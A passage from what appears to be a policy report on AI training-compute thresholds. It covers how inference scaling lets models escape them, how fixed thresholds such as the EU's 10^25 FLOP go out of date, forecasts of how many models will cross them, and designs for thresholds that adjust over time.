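Suppose the example model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem and uses a million tokens on each. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the attempts take 2 × 10^19 FLOP in total. About 300,000 problems like this would use as much compute as the training run.

A server with eight H100 chips could finish one of these tasks in about 1.4 hours at half of the chips' peak speed. Real inference is usually less efficient. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, runs at 5% to 20% of peak speed. At 10%, the task would take seven hours and cost about $170, assuming a price of $3 per chip-hour.

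The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues put the compute for attention at roughly 2 × layers × width × length of the preceding text, in FLOP per token. A network with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 has about 10^11 parameters. Halfway through a million-token text, attention would add 10^12 FLOP per token, five times the amount the formula gives. Developers have forms of attention that use less compute, and agents often work in shorter stretches, but 2 × 10^19 FLOP is best read as a minimum. Even at six times that figure, the task would cost about $1,000.

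### How much training can inference replace?

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson studied several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique could reduce training compute by about a factor of 10, typically in exchange for 10 to 100 times more inference compute.

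*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checked this against recent models. The paper came out of a fellowship at MIRI, which has proposed a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on the GPQA Diamond science test, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but these token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

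The difference in compute is probably smaller still. A model trained with a tenth of the compute usually has fewer parameters, so it uses less compute per token. If developers scale parameters and data equally as training compute grows, the smaller model uses about 3.2 times less compute per token. Using 14 times as many tokens then takes only about 4.5 times as much compute.

Running a model longer can substitute for training compute only up to a point. In every release period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. Newer models can use more tokens before their scores plateau, but how fast scores rise before then has not changed consistently.

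How well inference can replace training also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and used about nine times more compute to train the larger one. On SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. Inference therefore seems to be a poor replacement for training on the hardest tasks, although each comparison uses only two effort settings per model. The wider data are also limited, mostly cover science and mathematics, and rely on outside estimates of training compute. They don't include repeated attempts with selection, which could let inference replace more training on problems whose answers software can check.

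Developers who expect to run a model many times can also train it differently. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted equations that choose the number of parameters, training tokens and attempts together. A model with 1 billion parameters can make 70 attempts with the compute that a model with 70 billion uses for one. After accounting for this, they found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They then trained models of this kind and confirmed that they did better. However, these models all had fewer than 1 billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and a task counted as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect way to identify the correct answer.

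Training a smaller model on more data doesn't have to change the amount of compute that counts toward a legal threshold. A developer could train a model with 10^10 parameters on 10^14 tokens instead of one with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP either way. But the smaller model could then make 1,000 attempts at a task with the compute the larger one would need for 100.

### What a training threshold misses

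*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists inference, fine-tuning, model reuse and model expansion as ways around a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that inference, unlike the others, needs no further training. It also finds that the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code for frontier AI all leave inference out.

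In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord suggests a rough formula that adds 0.7 orders of magnitude of effective training compute for each order of magnitude of inference. With 10 times more inference, the example model would perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With 100 times more, it would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, above the thresholds in California and New York. The formula could hold only on tasks where the model hasn't reached its plateau.

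The same compute does count if the developer uses it for a later stage of training. The EU's method includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating most synthetic data, and New York's act expressly includes reinforcement learning. If the developer used another 6 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would double to 1.2 × 10^25 and cross the EU threshold. The total wouldn't change if customers instead used that compute to run the model on 300,000 hard tasks.

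Caparelli Piochi's real example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, well under the EU threshold. That result depended on long reasoning, but also on DeepSeek's efficient design and training data, so R1 doesn't show how much inference contributed on its own.

### Ord's two cases

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) is the fullest account of what inference scaling means for governance. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, published it in October 2025. Ord argues that the consequences depend on whether companies use the extra inference to serve customers or to train the next model.

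If AI companies use the extra inference compute to serve customers, each new model spreads more slowly. A company normally moves its training chips to inference when a model is finished, and can then run perhaps millions of copies. If each task takes 100 times more compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first systems to match people at a job might even cost more than hiring people, which would give safety researchers and policymakers time to study these systems before they spread.

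Stolen or published weights also become somewhat less valuable, because whoever has them must still pay for the inference. Ord makes an exception for someone who needs only a few excellent answers, such as how to obtain a biological weapon. That person can afford a lot of compute per answer, so more of the available models become good enough to be dangerous.

In Ord's example of the effect on thresholds, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference. Ruiloba Portilla considers the plateaus a reason to doubt this. At 14 times more tokens per factor of 10 in training, replacing a factor of 1,000 would take about 2,700 times more tokens, which is less than Ord allows, but a small model may not be able to make use of that many. Ord acknowledges the plateaus but points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini,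 the company's smallest reasoning model, and that scores kept improving over that range. Because the comparison involves different models, it doesn't show that one weak model could improve over the whole range.

Cost gives companies another reason not to rely on inference alone. Ord calculates that once most of a model's lifetime compute goes to serving customers, using 10 times more inference per answer raises the total cost almost tenfold. Using 10 times more training compute raises it only about threefold, because the model gets about three times larger and costs three times more to run. A company with millions of customers has good reason, then, to keep training larger models. This reason doesn't apply to someone with one important problem, who could use trillions of tokens on it before the cost approached that of training.

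In Ord's other case, companies use the extra inference during training. They might have a reasoning model write thousands of proofs and programs, keep the ones that pass checks, and train the next model on them. Repeating this could produce a loop called iterated distillation and amplification, in which each model uses a lot of extra inference to perform above its normal level and the next model learns to match that performance without it.

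DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible continuations for each move, and then trained its network to predict the results of the search. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185, against the earlier version's 3,739. Even without search, it reached 3,055, the level of a professional player. However, Go has clear rules and a definite winner, and Ord notes that no company is known to have made the loop work for language models.

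The table compares the two cases. Ord doesn't explicitly state the second case's effects on copies and weights, but they follow from his argument because the new model no longer needs the extra inference.

| | Extra inference for customers | Extra inference during training |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that can run at once | Fewer | About as many as before |
| Open or stolen weights | Somewhat less valuable, except for a few important tasks | More valuable, because the weights contain the gains |
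| Secrecy | Customers see what the model can do | A company can keep a much stronger model to itself |
| Compute thresholds | The extra compute doesn't count | The extra compute counts |

In the second case, the compute counts toward the threshold, but secrecy still weakens it. Ord says the EU's duties apply only when a company places the model on the market, so a developer could use a far stronger model internally without outside scrutiny. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Pistillo, which concludes instead that the AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how those duties would apply to inference.

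Ord made a stronger case against thresholds in the Forethought paper, published in February 2025. He predicted that scaling inference for customers would "derail the current paradigm" of governance through training compute, and he used the word "breaking" in a heading about the strategy. In the October version, he wrote "potentially undermine" and "complicate" instead. He also added the exception for weapons and said that governments need not abandon thresholds, because models with large training runs benefit from inference too and are still likely to be the most capable. These changes make the argument more convincing, since Ruiloba Portilla's data support the view that the link between training compute and capability is weaker but still exists.

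### Which case fits recent models?

The best evidence for the first case comes from Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, which compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model trained to reason, with an earlier Sonnet that Ord assumes was its starting point. Ord attributes the difference in their scores at equal numbers of tokens to reinforcement learning itself, and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

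| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers used up to 30 times more tokens. This comparison covers one pair of models from early in the development of reasoning models. The percentages also make the gains from training and from longer answers look more separate than they are, because the model couldn't have made good use of such long reasoning without reinforcement learning.

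Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer answers useful, but argues that the extra cost doesn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the cost had fallen roughly threefold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that only a $50,000 run can complete today might cost $500 to $2,000 in two years. Expensive runs by leading companies could therefore give regulators early warning of what cheaper models will soon do, if the companies report the results.

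GPT-5 is the clearest case of training compute and capability moving in opposite directions. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Post-training had usually taken about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, until new reasoning methods made post-training far more productive in late 2024. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

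OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, problems to train on and time, and its competitors were catching up. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. While post-training is a small part of training compute, a company can triple it without adding much to the total. Once it is as large as pre-training, further growth substantially raises the total counted under the law.

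Evidence from 2026 mostly fits that forecast. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attributed major recent gains to growth in compute for reinforcement learning. The coding-tool company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was using its new site in Abilene, Texas, to train what he hoped would be the world's best model, as quoted on the web page *GPT 6*. He gave no compute figure, so his remark doesn't confirm that GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-4.5.

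In November, Epoch AI still reported that leading models' training compute was growing 5× a year, but that figure is an average since 2020 and could hide a recent slowdown. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic also spend heavily on both research and inference. OpenAI gave research the larger share of its compute in 2024 and divided it about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. These figures don't show how much of the inference went to longer answers and how much to serving more customers.

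Both of Ord's cases are therefore happening to some degree, though not yet the full loop that AlphaGo Zero used. Reinforcement learning uses inference during training, and that compute counts toward existing thresholds, so the leading developers' models will probably stay above them. The thresholds are more likely to miss a much smaller model that someone runs for a long time on a few valuable tasks.

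### Can large-scale inference stay hidden?

Pre-training works best with all the chips in one place, whereas a company can spread inference over many sites. Ord concludes that data-centre monitoring, checks on cloud customers and chip export controls would all become less effective. (Export controls also depend on which chips suit inference.)

Inference for the public still takes a very large number of chips, wherever they are. A million tasks a day at 2 × 10^19 FLOP each would occupy about 2.3 million H100s running at 10% of peak speed. OpenAI's whole fleet was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so the move toward inference hasn't stopped companies from concentrating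 their chips. Ansari adds that the cloud providers that host training also serve inference, which gives regulators a familiar place to apply any future rules on running models.

Finding a site doesn't reveal what its owner is doing there. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs on the scale of GPT-4 every month. A company could serve customers from such a site for most of the year and still train a large model. Software can currently distinguish training from inference by how each uses the chips, but Ansari warns in the hardware survey that this may get harder as the two become more alike.

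Monitoring large sites also does little to stop someone who wants to run only a few harmful tasks. A single eight-chip server would take seven hours to complete each of the example tasks, so it could complete 100 of them in about a month. Far more compute than that is available outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that the top five developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

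## How quickly does a fixed compute threshold go out of date?

As a fixed threshold ages, it produces more false positives and more false negatives. The largest training runs keep growing, so each year more models exceed the threshold despite being far behind the leaders. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, so some models with the abilities that worried legislators stay below it.

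The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is already out of date in two ways. First, the largest training runs far exceed it. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model released in 2023, took about five times the threshold, and Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, took about fifty times the threshold. Second, DeepSeek-V3 falls below the threshold at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, even though it scores higher on Epoch AI's capability index than GPT-4, which is above it at 2.1 × 10^25.

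Whether these are errors depends on the purpose of the rule. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve, since lawmakers who meant the leading models of a particular date would have named the date. On that reading, a new model that only equals GPT-4 is not a miss, but a model barely over 10^25 FLOP is probably a false alarm. If the aim is instead to catch every model with some fixed dangerous ability, there are few false alarms, because a 10^25 FLOP model from 2026 can do more than one from 2023, but a growing number of models with that ability fall below the threshold and are missed. Governments generally want both to watch the leaders and to know who else has dangerous capabilities, so they have to worry about both errors.

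### Capabilities that slip below the line

Suppose training a model with a certain capability took 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes 10^25 / r^t FLOP, and a tenfold fall takes 1 / log10(r) years. The table applies this to three of the published rates. Its costs are based on H100 chips running at half their peak speed for $3 an hour each, so the original training run would have cost about $17 million.

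| Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in 2026 | Cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | about 4 × 10^23 FLOP | $620,000 |
| 10× | 1 year | 10^22 FLOP | $17,000 |
| 60× | 7 months | about 5 × 10^19 FLOP | $80 |

These rates measure different things: the 3× rate is based on historical pre-training, the 10× rate on a judgement about all training compute, and the 60× rate on catch-up on benchmarks. Any of them could change.

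The last row is implausible as a description of general ability. At 60× a year, a developer could now match 2023's leading capabilities for about the price of training nanochat, which only matches GPT-2. DeepSeek-V3 outscored GPT-4 21 months later with about a sixth of the compute, which suggests that the compute needed fell by at least 2.9× a year. The rate for the whole period since 2023 is probably between those in the first two rows, with the 10× rate a better guide to recent progress.

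According to *The Closing Window*, a government can respond by lowering the threshold while developers still need large clusters that it monitors. Lowering the threshold no longer helps later, when developers can train the same model on a small cluster that nobody monitors. One server with eight H100s performs about 10^22 FLOP, the amount in the middle row, in a month at half its peak speed. In the paper's final stage, a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

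Even before then, lowering the threshold to keep covering the same capability would bring in many more developers. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, about ten times as many as it had found above 10^25.

### How many models will cross the line?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the number of released models above each threshold. They began with the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1× a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4× and 6.3×, with weights they admit are subjective. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

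The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The fourth column gives the approximate number of new models each year, which is that year's median minus the previous year's.

| End of year | Total above 10^25 FLOP | Total above 10^26 FLOP | New above 10^25 that year | New within a factor of 10 of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 22 | 14 |
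| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 48 | 15 |

The last two columns show how false alarms increase. In 2025, about a third of new models above the EU's threshold are less than a tenth the size of the largest model. By 2028, that share rises to about two-thirds.

The total number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster than linearly but more slowly than exponentially because of how developers have divided their compute. In 2023, models within a factor of 10 of the largest took about 90% of all training compute, and models in the next tenfold band took about 9%. A model in the lower band uses roughly a tenth as much compute, so the two bands contain about the same number of models. The forecast has about 15 new models a year in the top band. When the largest run passes 10^28 FLOP, there are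 three tenfold bands between it and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with about 45 new models a year in them. As the largest runs grow, more bands lie above the threshold, so more new models exceed it each year.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and their intervals contained every actual count. This is a weak test because they had fitted their forecasting model to data from the same years. Their figure of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 was close to the 24 in Epoch AI's data, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to its recorded value.

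Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects faster growth. It estimates about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Its aggressive scenario reaches 528 by 2030. In its conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and only one or two developers sustain that investment, but the count still grows from about 10 by 2027 to 61 by 2030. False alarms would therefore continue even if the leading developers slowed down.

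All these figures are probably too low for models well behind the leaders. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's list of notable models, which covers models that set a record, attracted many citations or users, cost more than $1 million to train, or have historical importance. Few small models qualify, and only 156 of the 324 known models above 10^23 FLOP were on the list. The undercount at 10^25 will get worse as that amount of compute becomes ordinary.

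### The forecasts against the count so far

Epoch AI has identified 33 public models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it thinks are below it but can't confidently rule out. The newest models on the list date from about the middle of 2025. A straight line between Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 gives 34 models by mid-2025, so their forecast was on track.

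Models above 10^26 FLOP have been slower to arrive. The list includes only two, xAI's Grok 3 and, as a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Adding Grok 4 brings the count to three by July 2025, the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had seemed an obvious candidate, comes out at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The lag is consistent with the shift toward post-training in late 2024, but it may not last. California's law, like New York's, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, so a developer can cross the threshold without a larger pre-training run.

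The list doesn't extend far enough to test the forecasts for the end of 2026, which are 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 above 10^26. The supply of chips has kept pace, however. The analysis that Kumar and Manning weighted most heavily put growth in the world's AI computing capacity at 2.25× a year, and Epoch AI now reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year. The assumption that 40% of compute goes into training released models is less certain. Kumar and Manning note that public estimates of this share vary widely.

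Outsiders also can't estimate training compute very precisely. Epoch AI treats its "confident" estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones to within 10 and its "speculative" ones to within 30. When a company discloses nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. Epoch AI declined to use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because a newer model probably needed less compute than its scores would imply. Algorithmic progress therefore both weakens a fixed threshold and makes it harder for anyone but the developer to tell whether a model exceeds it.

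The number of models above a threshold differs from the number a regulator has to deal with. Epoch AI counts a base model and all its later versions once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a single entry. Kumar and Manning add that the EU's rules don't apply to models available only in China and may not apply to video generators, but can apply to companies that modify someone else's model. In California and New York, most duties also depend on revenue. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes New York's law as applying in practice to a handful of companies. A revenue test reduces the burden of regulating low-risk models that exceed the threshold, but it doesn't catch high-risk models that fall below it.

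### Hooker's case against thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024), the best-known critic of these thresholds, doubts that they were ever in the right place and calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Neither the EU nor the United States gave a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. To justify a number, they would have had to predict which abilities appear at which scale, but scaling laws reliably predict only the error on the next token.

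Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among those with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in training compute, though, because developers train small models on more text. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, while Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 4 × 10^24, or five times as much. Falcon was also unusually inefficient. Comparisons like this show that FLOP counts are a poor way to rank individual models, but not that leading developers can do without large training runs.

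A stronger example is the separate threshold of 10^23 operations that President Biden's executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A model called xTrimoPGLM had already used six times that much compute, but it wasn't clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data, even if the model learned the same skills. Within a year, the threshold was therefore too broad in one way and too narrow in another. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure that thresholds make sense in biology, where data quality matters more and training takes about a hundredth as much compute.

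Hooker argues that fixed limits work for things that hardly change, such as the blood alcohol level at which driving becomes dangerous. For AI, Hooker prefers a threshold that moves automatically and a risk index that includes measures besides compute.

### The reply that a threshold is only a filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They reply that Hooker's essay misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which is only to identify the models that need evaluation. The EU's law partly works this way, since a provider can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

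*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the publication *Transformer*, defends the same two-stage system on grounds of cost. Without a first filter, governments would have to demand expensive safety tests of every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no danger, and many start-ups couldn't afford them.

This handles false alarms well. If a harmless model crosses the line, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, and the second stage can exempt it. This works as long as someone has the capacity to run that stage properly, which gets harder if 48 new models arrive in a year instead of 22. Heim and Koessler warn that testers can't easily prove that a model lacks a capability, and that developers may deliberately make a model do badly on a test.

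Using a compute threshold to decide which models to evaluate is a poor way to avoid missing dangerous ones. Models below the threshold are never evaluated, so even excellent evaluations can't catch the dangerous ones among them. The threshold therefore has to miss very few dangerous models, but it misses more each year as algorithms improve. The Transformer article concedes that models like o1 could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. It suggests also requiring tests for any model with capabilities similar to those above the threshold, which it calls "a bit of a fudge". Under that rule, a developer would have to know what a model can do before knowing whether to test it.

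Heim and Koessler's partial response is that the harm from a given capability can decline. If software companies have fixed the flaws that a 2026 model can find, it matters less who can train such a model in 2028. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how quickly a threshold might need to fall. Such a decline in harm is plausible for hacking, but less so for biological weapons, where defences take much longer to build.

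### What time does to the filter

The filter does much better at catching new dangers than at catching old ones. A new capability will usually appear first in a leading developer's model, and leading models are moving further above any fixed line. How long that capability then stays above the line depends on the size of the model that first had it:

time until it slips below = log(leading run / threshold) / log(r)

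The table uses GPT-4 and Grok 4 as the leading runs, and assumes that later developers train their own models from scratch.

| Threshold and leading run | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4 (2023) | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 10^25 FLOP, Grok 4 (2025) | 43 months | 20 months | 11 months |
| 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 (2025) | 18 months | 8 months | 5 months |

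The EU's threshold gave only a few months of coverage for a capability that first appeared in GPT-4. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, it gives well over a year for one that first appeared in Grok 4, because leading developers now train with far more compute than the threshold. The growth in training runs that causes false alarms therefore also delays misses, at least for new capabilities. This benefit disappears if a leading developer makes its advance with a smaller run, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5, or if followers use distillation.

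Hooker warned in 2024 that thresholds risked being "decorative", since no released model had reached 10^26 FLOP and only a handful had reached 10^25. That objection is weaker now because those facts have changed. Hooker's objection that capable models can fall below the threshold has become stronger. It was mostly a prediction in 2024, but DeepSeek-V3 is now a clear example.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler described 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP as the range of the leading models, and anything lower as a very cautious threshold. By that scheme, 10^25 FLOP is now the cautious choice, with a wide margin of safety and many false alarms. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which used to be above every released model, is now within the range of the leading group.

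The difference matters most for the first developers to catch up with the leaders. A developer with a tenth of Grok 4's compute can train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American ones. In hacking, the best open-weight model trails the leaders by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If its developer has about a tenth of the leaders' compute, the first publicly downloadable model with a new hacking ability could come from a company with no duties in California or New York. The EU could remove many false alarms by raising its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, the threshold would then cover a capability first seen in Grok 4 for only 8 months instead of 20.

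## Can a threshold be written to keep pace?

A law can include a method for changing its threshold instead of relying on one fixed number. The main designs differ in what they tie the number to and who can change it, and two of them let AI companies change it.

| Design | What sets the number | Who can move it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | An official judgement that the old number is out of date | An agency or legislature | The decision comes late or never |
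| Scheduled formula | A fixed rate of change each year | Nobody, once the law has passed | The trend behind the formula changes |
| Frontier-relative threshold | A fraction of the largest training run | The company with the largest run | It rises past models that are still dangerous |
| Open-weight comparison | The most powerful open-weight model | Anyone who publishes a stronger one | Control ends just as the capability spreads |
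| Company size or spending | An amount of money | The legislature | A small company trains a dangerous model |
| Tested capability | Results of evaluations | The agency that judges them | Nobody tests the dangerous model |

### Review by officials

The EU relies on review but sets no timetable for it. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant changes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also describes adjustment as a duty, but the Commission decides when it is needed. The Commission must review the act's list of high-risk uses every year, whereas another set of its answers (European Commission, 2025) lists the compute threshold only among the things the Commission can change. It would change the threshold through a delegated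 act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months.

California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's threshold of 10^26 operations and make recommendations every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can change the threshold. The law directs the department to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A plain FLOP count fits these criteria better than most alternatives.

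President Biden's executive order used a third arrangement. Its 10^26 figure was provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace it with technical conditions and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order before the department finished the first set.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed a fuller review process for the EU in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They want reviews at regular intervals, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold in between. They also give reviewers a target that Article 51(3) lacks, which is to set the threshold so that it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They prefer this target because following a fixed capability gets harder as algorithms improve. They acknowledge that science alone can't settle which models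 to cover or when to update the number, since both depend on what the law is for. They add that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, which is a good argument for short intervals between reviews.

### What the EU has done so far

Pressure to change the EU's threshold began before the duties took effect. In July 2025, independent experts who had helped write the risk sections of the EU's code of practice called for a higher threshold and a much larger AI Office, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Bertuzzi reported that month, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, as well as a way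 for companies to contest their classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that the same note gave low priority to the criteria for designating models individually. By April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a new threshold, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the existing one within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

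The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP when enforcement began. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted in May 2026, amended other parts of the act but did not change the threshold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced neither a new threshold nor a designated model. The Commission also has not publicly confirmed designating any model below the threshold because of the model's capabilities.

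The Commission has only recently had much of the staff and expert support it needs to do so. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that first met shortly before enforcement began. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is roughly one person for each new model that Kumar and Manning expect to cross the EU's threshold this year.

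The EU's experience so far is evidence against review without a deadline. Lawmakers chose the threshold in 2023, and governments and experts have been calling it outdated since at least mid-2025. If the Commission had to decide every year whether to change the threshold, it would at least have to explain itself, even when it changed nothing.

### Numbers that move on their own

A law could avoid the delay with a scheduled formula that multiplies the threshold by a fixed factor each year. Companies would then know the threshold years ahead, but the factor is hard to choose. Suppose the EU had started at 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 and raised the threshold 5× a year, the average growth rate of leading training runs. The threshold would now be about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, two and a half times the largest run that Epoch AI knows of. The rule would cover no models unless a company has kept a run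 above the threshold secret.

A formula that lowers the threshold over time is just as sensitive to the assumed rate of decline. If lawmakers assumed that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, but it fell by a factor of 10, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. Published estimates of the annual decline differ by more than these two rates do.

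A frontier-relative threshold depends on actual training runs instead of a forecast. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule for models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run would cover about 15 new models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. That is close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine, so an agency could plan its staffing around it.

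The interval is wide partly because the count depends on how concentrated the industry is. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on past years, they let the largest run use from 5% to 50% of the compute for all models released that year. At 50%, at most two developers could train at that scale, while at 5%, up to 20 could. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to join the leading group, which would raise the count.

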